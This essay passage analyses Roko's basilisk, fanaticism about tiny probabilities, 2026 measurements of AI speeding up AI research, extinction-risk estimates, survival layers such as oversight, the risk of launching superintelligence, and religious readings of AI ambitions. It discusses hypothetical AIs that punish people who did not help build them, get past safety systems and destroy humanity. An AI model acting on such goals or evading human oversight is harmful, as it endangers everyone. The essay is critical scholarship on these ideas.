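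Wilkinson also thinks people should distrust their feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because they handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This result is a reason to be cautious about the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong when the chance is one in a billion.

### Whether distant lives should matter

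Other arguments for fanaticism concern events that a choice cannot affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, the value of saving lives today could depend on how well things went in ancient Egypt. A long and happy Egyptian history might bring the world so close to the limit that saving more lives would add little value. Beckstead and Thomas find this unacceptable, as does Wilkinson, who develops a related case about the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option now, even though she knows she would not prefer it after enough research into the valley's history, whatever the research found.

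Russell shows that the general principles behind these arguments cause problems for fanaticism too. One principle is that distant lives which a choice cannot affect should make no difference to which option is better. In lottery *W*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, creating 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Lottery *X* has the same probabilities but creates one life fewer in each case: 1, 3, 7 and so on. Lottery *Y* has the same probabilities and prizes as *X*. *W* is clearly better than either. The principle then implies that *W* here and another *W* in a distant galaxy must be better than *X* here and *Y* there.

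But one extra coin toss is enough to arrange *X* and *Y* like this:

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | 1 | 2 × *W* − 1 |
| *Y* | 2 × *W* − 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 × *W* | 2 × *W* |

The odds for *X* and *Y* are as before, yet together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*. Since an outcome can't be better than itself, either distant lives sometimes affect which option is better, or the value of an outcome depends on more than the number of happy lives.

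Russell finds a similar conflict in the Indus Valley argument. It relies on the principle that one option is not better than another if, whatever the answer to some question, it would not be better. Together with a modest rule that favors better odds of better outcomes, that principle implies fanaticism is false. Narrower principles that cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes can still support fanaticism, but Russell sees no clear reason to accept them while rejecting the general ones. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

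Fanaticism has other drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

Much of this debate is about what is good for the world, but the basilisk mainly appeals to self-interest, which weakens the case for giving in. A person's own suffering can't happen in ancient Egypt, so the arguments from distant events have less force (although it would be odd if her past suffering made future torture matter less). Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism on the grounds that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but no one lives long enough for one-in-a-billion gambles to average out. Wilkinson rejects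 this argument for moral choices, because countless people make them, but allows that it has some appeal when a person is deciding about her own life.

### What each view implies for the basilisk

For someone who puts a limit on how bad things can be, the answer depends on the limit and on what the AI supposedly demands. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad as giving up a career or a fortune, a one-in-a-billion chance of torture is at most a thousandth as bad as that loss, and so doesn't justify it. The same chance may still justify giving up one dollar, since torture could easily be more than a billion times as bad as losing a dollar.

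Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can dismiss the basilisk if she really does put it at one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an example of a threshold. No sensible threshold would exclude Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500, so he needed a reason to think that it was too high. (Many people who warn about ordinary AI risk also give probabilities far above such thresholds, so this rule doesn't dispose of their warnings either.)

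A person who is fairly sure that fanaticism is false may still make fanatical choices. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility across the theories she takes seriously, even a little confidence in a fanatical theory makes her choices fanatical. They regard this as a possible objection to this method. She could instead act on the theory she finds most likely.

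A committed fanatic can't dismiss the basilisk for being improbable, but she must also count every other remote possibility with enormous stakes. These include the opposite basilisk, which would torture people who helped build it, and Pascal's heaven, whose infinite reward would outweigh any finite torture. By her own rule, she has a stronger reason to seek heaven than to work at an AI company. Even if she leaves out infinite rewards, she has no reason to help build the AI until she can say why it would be more likely to torture people who held back than people who helped.

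## Which superintelligence forecasts can guide a decision

Most forecasts about superintelligence have nothing to do with punishment. Some people expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, and some fear that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Like Roko, they are talking about machines that nobody has built, so it is tempting to dismiss them for the same reasons. Four tests help to tell whether that is fair:

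- Evidence: has anyone observed anything that bears on how likely the forecast is?
- Causation: would the proposed act change the outcome by ordinary cause and effect?
- Opposites: is there an equally plausible scenario in which the same act does harm?
- Error: would the act still be sensible if the forecast turned out to be wrong?

Suppose someone gives money to an AI project because she fears the basilisk. No observation bears on whether a future AI would punish people for having refused to help it. Her gift might cause a punishing AI to spare her, but it also makes that AI slightly more likely to exist. An AI that punishes people who helped build it is about as plausible, which is a reason to keep the money. If neither AI arrives, she has given up her savings out of fear and may have sped up a dangerous technology.

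The tests apply to a forecast and an action together. A forecast that AI will soon speed up its own development might justify making companies publish their measurements, but not banning AI research worldwide. Whether a forecast justifies an action depends on how good the evidence is and how burdensome the action would be.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three leading AI companies or their reviewers published measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The most detailed was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

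METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to passages the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

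METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure it collected, which came from informal polls where Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The employees answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

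Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

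OpenAI's figures show rapid but uneven improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

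OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Its researchers also credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI estimated its overall progress at 16.4 points a year on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimated the field's progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, far from double, though the two estimates cover different periods.

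Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

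Each company used its own index, so nobody can say how much of the difference between them is real. Still, there is now evidence about the quantity that Yudkowsky called *k*, the further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting an improvement in itself. Even a true doubling would not show that *k* is above 1. Suppose that every unit of progress made by people leads to half a unit more through AI, which leads to a quarter, and so on:

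1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Here *k* is only 0.5. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it would gradually stop if people stopped contributing. The worry is that *k* may be rising. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review.

Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, less than a year away. He expects a transition that fast would probably kill everyone. METR measured neither the timing nor the danger. Its report is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, weaker evidence that the speed-up will continue, and almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would do to people.

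That is enough to justify some actions, such as the legal requirement OpenAI wants for AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. This rule would give governments and the public information they now lack. Compliance would cost companies little compared with their other expenses, and the published figures would also show if progress slowed. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is the best reason to think publication could do harm. But it applies much more to the methods behind a speed-up than to its size, so a rule could require companies to publish the size and show the methods to reviewers in confidence.

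### What staff, the public and outside experts expect

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level depend heavily on who is asked and what the question is. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a survey Anthropic published in October, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how long its progress would last.

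The Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel about a broader milestone, an AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Both dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century.

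The staff's forecast and the panel's could both be true, because one great discovery in biology by 2030 would not mean that AI was better than the best lawyers, editors and air traffic planners. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR had examined Anthropic's data. Anthropic's staff have seen models that the public has not, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of them own shares in it.

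No group of forecasters has a record on superintelligence that would show whether to trust it. Someone making plans can instead look for choices that make sense whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050. Learning how to test dangerous systems is one, because the tests will be useful whenever the systems arrive. Spending one's pension because money will soon be worthless makes sense only if the earliest forecasts are right.

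### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are harder to defend than estimates of its progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and a survey of the sky. Extinction caused by AI has no earlier cases and no well-tested theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment, which nobody can check against past results.

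Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen finds the danger plausible but notes that well-informed people disagree intensely about it. He thinks their intuitions depend heavily on their professional backgrounds and rarely change after a few examples.

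Nielsen also gives an example from nuclear weapons research, where theory led to one correct prediction and one serious error. Before American scientists tested large hydrogen bombs, physicists correctly calculated that such an explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. But the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay inert. The designers had much better theory than anyone has for superintelligence.

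The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that doing nothing also assumes a probability. A government that declines to regulate AI because the risk is unknown is acting as if the risk were low enough to ignore. Suppose that a safety rule costs 1 unit and would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of its current value *p*, and that extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

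*p* × 0.1 × 10,000 > 1

which means if *p* is above 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament are higher than that, so the experts and the superforecasters can agree on the rule without agreeing on the risk. If the rule cost 20 units, it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 2%. The experts would then favour it and the superforecasters would not.

So unreliable estimates do the most damage when the proposed action requires large sacrifices. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help across a wide range of estimates, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) called for making society more resilient to whatever harms AI causes. Someone can justify acting on a 3% risk without fanaticism about tiny probabilities, but she needs a reason to think the risk is nearer 3% than 0.03%.

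### Four ways to survive

One way to make such an estimate less mysterious is to break it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might come through:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
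- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the four chances of failure multiplied together. Each chance assumes that the layers before it have already failed. For example, someone who gives the layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success gets

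0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The answer varies enormously with the inputs:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
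| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance. Her estimate runs from about 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, apparently a slip, since 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.316.)

Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. If each layer has the same chance of success, keeping the total risk below 1% requires that chance to be at least 68%, even when all the earlier layers have failed. They think each layer faces serious trouble. A ban would require rival countries to give up something each of them wants. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small yearly risks add up.

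The calculation combines four guesses without adding evidence, and its result depends on how many layers one counts. The three philosophers treat one scenario, in which hostile AIs are locked in a stable conflict with one another and never destroy humanity, as an extreme case of oversight. Counting it as a separate layer with a 50% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. The philosophers also define destruction broadly, including a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their estimates cover a few thousand years, so they shouldn't be compared directly with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

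The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that their approach is to assume humanity will be destroyed and ask what could prevent it, whereas the usual approach is to assume it will survive and ask what could go wrong. A sceptic can no longer dismiss stories of disaster just by calling them speculative, because stories of survival are speculative too.

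The four layers are more useful for comparing actions than for producing an overall estimate, because each layer calls for different work. Someone who relies on a technical plateau has little to do about extinction and can work on AI's everyday harms. Someone who relies on oversight should build better tools for catching dangerous systems. Someone who hopes for a ban might want the public to see how dangerous AI can be, which leads to the uncomfortable argument that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely.

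### Whether safety work could make things worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip, which would let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so the bystander should not give her the chalk.

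The corresponding argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse the result will be. Third, safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do things that they expect to make matters worse. If all four are true, people should not make AI safer.

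*AI Survival Stories* illustrates the argument with a scenario. In 2030, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the disaster was averted, nobody bans further research. In 2040, a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

People who think safety can improve faster than danger will reject the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a tired operator or a faulty switch. They add that even if safety is usually ahead, a brief lapse could be enough once AI is powerful. Other critics would limit the damage from a failure rather than prevent it. Such work makes failures less harmful however powerful AI becomes, so it doesn't require safeguards that never fail.

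The argument also applies only to safety measures that let AI become more powerful. The philosophers exempt measures like sterilizing surgical instruments, because sterilization does not make the next generation of instruments more dangerous. Some AI safety work does let AI become more powerful, since companies can sell more powerful systems once they can control them. But a rule that makes a company wait for test results before it trains a larger model slows AI's growth in power.

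The argument is weakest when someone has to act on it. Suppose a person could prevent an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, letting it happen would save more lives on average only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 800,000. That is a small reduction, but the accident could as easily raise the chance. A frightened government might move AI research into a secret military programme, or rival countries might each decide they had to control the technology first. The person would be accepting 10,000 deaths without knowing whether they would make extinction more or less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the downside of preventing accidents is hard to estimate and that their argument does not show that any particular accident should be allowed.

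They recommend the milder step of making sure that accidents and near misses lead to restrictions on dangerous research. This doesn't require anyone to withhold a safety measure, and public investigations of accidents are useful even if AI never threatens humanity.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom has asked what level of risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that goes well would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Launching one immediately carries a risk *x* of killing everyone. It raises average life expectancy if

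(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life instead, the cut-off falls to 33.3%.

The answer also changes if people can make the launch safer by waiting, or if they care less about years in the distant future. For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's models recommend the following:

| How fast safety work reduces the risk | All years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Same discount, but life becomes twice as good |
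|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% a year | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% a year | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |

The wait is 9.4 years because waiting longer would then allow about as many deaths as it prevents. By that point the risk has fallen from 50% to about 19%, and another year of safety work would lower it by only about two percentage points. Roughly the same share of people, whom a successful launch would have saved, would die during that year.

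The top row shows how much the advice depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years today, and an average of 1,400 is worth only about 33. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18/33, or roughly 44%, which is below the assumed 50% risk. A modest change in how much people value the distant future therefore changes the advice from "launch now" to "never launch". If life after the launch would be twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to about 72%, and the advice is again to launch.

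Critics took Bostrom's paper as an argument for racing ahead. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, even though it sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom says his models do not imply any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, which could justify a much longer wait. He also leaves out simulations and non-causal decision theories, on which the basilisk depends, because he thinks they would obscure simpler points.

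Launching a superintelligence at a 50% risk of killing everyone would do badly on the error test, because nobody could correct the mistake. In many cases, Bostrom's more detailed models instead favour pausing for a few months to a few years once such a system exists but before anyone releases it widely, so that researchers can study the actual system. In the version with safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so developers need much less confidence in any forecast made beforehand. Bostrom warns that the tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

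## What immanentizing the eschaton means and whether it describes AI work

Some critics of AI companies care less about the evidence for a forecast than about the kind of story it is. They hear a promise of heaven on earth from people who believe they have outgrown religion. They call this "immanentizing the eschaton", a phrase that goes back to the political philosopher Eric Voegelin. Voegelin lost his university post in Vienna after Nazi Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and he narrowly escaped arrest by the Gestapo. In the United States he tried to explain where movements like Nazism came from, most famously in *The New Science of Politics* (1952).

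"Eschaton" comes from the Greek word for "last", and "immanent" means within the world and its history. To immanentize the eschaton is therefore to expect that the completion Christians traditionally expected from beyond history will come within it.

### Voegelin's argument

The first Christians expected Christ to return soon and set up his kingdom. When he did not, the church slowly came to place perfection outside history. This was hard to reconcile with the Book of Revelation, which says that Christ will reign on earth with his saints for a thousand years. Augustine, writing in the early fifth century, dismissed the literal reading as "ridiculous fables". He held that the thousand years were the age of the church, which had already begun and would last until the Last Judgment. On this view, empires rise and fall, but worldly history has no goal, and no government can save anyone's soul.

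Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot, broke with Augustine at the end of the twelfth century by matching history to the Trinity. An age of the Father had given way to an age of the Son, and an age of the Spirit would follow, in which people would live like perfect monks and no longer need the church. Joachim calculated that the second age would end in 1260. Voegelin thought modern politics had inherited four ideas from him:

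- history falls into three ages, and the third is the last;
- a leader opens the final age;
- a prophet knows the course of history in advance;
- people in the final age are so perfect that they can live together without institutions.

Voegelin saw Joachim's three ages in Marx's sequence of primitive communism, class society and final communism, and in the Nazis' Third Reich. Joachim relied on God to bring the new age. In Voegelin's account, people began to think only in the eighteenth century that progress needed no help from outside the world.

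He called this a theoretical fallacy. History extends into an unknown future, so nobody can observe it as a whole, and it has no essence (he used Plato's word, *eidos*). A Christian who hopes for fulfilment beyond history knows that this is a hope, but someone who announces that history is moving towards communism treats an object of faith as a knowable fact.

A reader doesn't have to be a Christian to accept this argument, which is also narrower than it seems. Voegelin denied that anyone can know what history is *for*, which leaves room for predictions about particular events. People will be able to check a company's prediction that AI will cure most cancers by 2040, but they will never be able to check whether AI is what history has been leading up to.

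Voegelin attributed seven centuries of this mistake to the uncertainty of faith, not to stupidity or dishonesty. Faith offers no proof, and he thought many people cannot bear that. If they believe they know how history ends, they also believe they know their own place in it. He called this supposed knowledge Gnosticism, after ancient sects that taught salvation through a special insight, or *gnosis*.

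The political danger follows from the fallacy. People who think they know how history will end stop attending to ordinary cause and effect, and when a plan fails they blame whoever didn't do what the plan required. They try to discredit their critics and refuse to read them. If they win power, the result is totalitarian rule. They may also bring about what they most want to avoid. Voegelin's example was the politicians of the 1930s, who responded to the Nazis with moral indignation when a minor effort, made in time, could have stopped them.

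The conservative writer William F. Buckley turned Voegelin's idea into the slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton!", which Young Americans for Freedom adopted in the 1960s and 1970s. Voegelin had argued that it is impossible to bring the end of history into history, but that people can do great damage by acting as if they could. The slogan sounds more like advice against any large attempt to improve the world.

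### Gnostics, progress and stolen property

Voegelin applied the word "Gnostic" to Puritans, Enlightenment philosophers, liberals, Marxists and Nazis. He counted hopes of abolishing war and want among the milder symptoms of Gnosticism. Because the label covers both Hitler and many of the people who fought him, it reveals little about either. In *Voegelin's "Gnosticism" Reconsidered*, Eugene Webb quotes the theologian Thomas Altizer's complaint that Voegelin "finds everything to be Gnostic". Webb thinks this is an exaggeration, but he would like a more precise and less polemical term that fits current historical scholarship.

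Ancient Gnostics typically wanted to escape the material world, whereas modern revolutionaries want to perfect it, which is a historical problem for Voegelin's comparison. He knew about this difference and explained it by the confidence of a growing medieval society. But he relied mostly on secondary sources, because the Gnostic texts found at Nag Hammadi in Egypt were not yet widely available. VoegelinView's *The Concept of Gnosticism and the Analysis of Spiritual Disorder* ranks his analysis among the greatest accomplishments of twentieth-century political science, but argues that the concept of Gnosticism "has lost its theoretical viability". Critics who use Voegelin against AI companies would do better to keep his argument about history and leave out the Gnostics.

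Other critics rejected the whole practice of finding religion in secular thought. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who had supervised Voegelin's doctorate, argued that a theory with no God in it is not a religion, however much hope it inspires.

The most probing version of this dispute was between two German philosophers. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is the Christian hope of salvation transferred to this world. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He pointed out that "secularization" had referred to states' seizure of church property, and he thought historians who applied the word to ideas should meet the standard of proof for a seizure. They should identify the ideas that were taken, show that they first belonged to Christianity, and show that someone took them.

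Blumenberg did not think that anyone could do this for progress. Christian eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extends into the future something that is already going on. The idea of progress also had its own sources. Astronomers had noticed that their measurements became more accurate as observations accumulated over periods much longer than one life, and writers had argued about whether modern literature could equal that of Greece and Rome. By the time the idea appeared, the end of the world inspired more dread than hope. In Blumenberg's view, modern thinkers inherited from Christianity the question of where history as a whole is going, and filled the place left by the Christian answer with their own.

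Torbidoni (2020), in *Secularization, a valid category?*, defends Löwith against Blumenberg. Torbidoni reads Löwith as using "secularization" to mean that people once expected fulfilment beyond the world and later expected it within the world, not that some substance passed intact from the church to the modern world. Blumenberg's contrast between an end from outside history and a future within it is then no objection, because it describes the same shift. Löwith also accepted that science and technology advance, but he rejected the further belief that human nature will improve until evil disappears.

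This saves Löwith's thesis but makes it harder to prove. If only the expectation of a better future survived from Christianity, people may have got it from watching their instruments improve rather than from the church.

People express both kinds of expectation when they talk about AI. OpenAI estimates that its agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026, which is progress of the kind Blumenberg described. Someone could expect that improvement to continue without having heard of the Last Judgment. The idea that one invention will permanently end death and poverty is closer to what Löwith had in mind, and the same people often hold both expectations.

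### No more death or want

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that AI will speed up medicine until it reaches an "escape velocity", at which most people now alive could live as long as they want. He added that there was "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible", in a passage quoted in a June 2026 *Palladium* essay. The investor Marc Andreessen was less guarded in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which looked forward to people becoming "technological supermen".

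Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the pattern in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), before most of today's AI companies existed. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a new one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same sequence in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape their failing bodies by moving their minds into machines. Adam Becker, a journalist trained in astrophysics, calls such hopes an ideology of technological salvation in *More Everything Forever* (2025) and argues that many of them conflict with what scientists know about brains, bodies and space travel.

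Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026) warns against seeking transcendence by earthly means instead of through faith. According to Palladium, its argument rests on personalism, the Catholic doctrine that human dignity comes from a spiritual likeness to God. An AI can imitate language and even empathy but has no such likeness, so the Pope denies that it could have a conscience, however well it answers questions about ethics. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, sat beside him at the launch and said that the company needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". The Palladium essay describes the launch as a show of unity that hid a deep disagreement about whether people should accept their limits.

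The Pope can object to a counterfeit heaven because he believes in a real one. An atheist needs a different objection, since she doesn't believe that extending life intrudes on God's domain. Curing diseases is also hard to object to. People were trying to end smallpox long before they succeeded in 1980, and nobody now considers the vaccine heretical. The promise of longer lives and cured diseases becomes eschatological when someone expects one invention to solve every problem, with no new ones afterwards.

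### A last judgment

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, complains to the historian Nils Gilman (2026) in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that people talking about AI consider only two outcomes, immortality in heaven on earth and the death of everyone. Kelly, who is religious, calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly better, unevenly, with new problems at every step. He thinks people recognize a singularity only in retrospect. Nobody living through the invention of language, for example, announced that it was about to change everything. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, so a singularity can always seem about to happen.

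Gilman applies Voegelin's phrase both to people who expect superabundance and to people who expect extinction. He argues that both groups think a technical process is about to determine how history ends.

The best-known picture of what that verdict might be comes from Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over control. In 2014 this was a fear, but by 2025 Musk was saying that it increasingly appeared to be true. If it were, the whole human past would have been preparation for something else. In The Immanent Frame in August 2026, Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, discussed a gentler version of this handover that she found in writing by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding"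 of progress. He also announces an intelligence age after the agrarian and industrial ones, which gives history three ages, as Joachim did.

A last judgment in the strict sense also sorts people by what they have done. Roko's Basilisk includes this, with a judge, a record of each person's deeds, a form of resurrection in simulated copies, and a hell for those who knew the truth and held back. Ordinary forecasts of extinction don't, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned about it. Beth Singler uses the Basilisk as her case study in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* and connects it with older religious arguments such as Pascal's wager. She calls the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own an example of implicit religion, which is roughly a commitment that works like religion in people's lives though they don't call it religious. She found this striking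 in a community that wanted to perfect human reason and derided religion.

Her description fits the readers who lost sleep over the basilisk better than it fits LessWrong as a whole, because most of the site's users seem to have thought Roko's argument was bad.

### A chosen few

Gilman describes a small caste of initiates who believe they are supervising the end of history, which lets company leaders see themselves as prophets. In *Conjuring the End* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz finds instructions for this in a business book by Peter Thiel, an early donor to the Singularity Institute. Thiel advised founders to build companies around secrets and wrote that "a great company is a conspiracy to change the world". Schwarz argues that people who could plausibly claim to know humanity's future have always gained power from that claim.

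The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres question the values that the chosen few would build into their machines. In an influential 2024 paper, they traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argued that these movements descend from eugenics and still rank people by intelligence. On this account, aligning an AI with the movements' values would be a danger rather than a safeguard.

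Van Geuns doubts that descent from eugenics proves so much. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so she writes in The Immanent Frame that the link is "too pervasive to function as a simple taint". She finds a closer connection in an ambition that Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, stated openly. In 1904 he said that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", because he wanted science to take over religion's authority in politics and private life.

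A few companies also have a less mystical reason to think they have to be the ones to build advanced AI. Each believes that if it stopped, a more careless rival would go on. This belief may be self-serving, but an arms manufacturer could hold it without any thought of salvation.

### Guilt for delay

Andreessen states this part of the charge most bluntly in his manifesto. He wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was kept from existing could have prevented them. Roko's AI reasons similarly when it blames donors for the deaths that occur before it arrives.

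There is something to the arithmetic. If an AI really could prevent deaths, a needless delay would be terrible, as it would be with a vaccine. Some of Andreessen's examples, such as car crashes, don't require a superintelligence at all. But he counts only one side. At Roko's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year. Suppose, generously, that a superintelligence would end all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that it might instead kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of the second outcome by

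55 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Whether a year of safety work could achieve that is a question for engineers, and people who think it could are not murderers. The word "murder" also turns a dispute about risk into one between the innocent and the guilty. Elke Schwarz notes that the manifesto has a section called "The Enemy", which includes bureaucracy, ethics and sustainability. Voegelin expected people who are certain how history should end to see anyone who disagrees as standing in the way.

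### Replies to the religious reading

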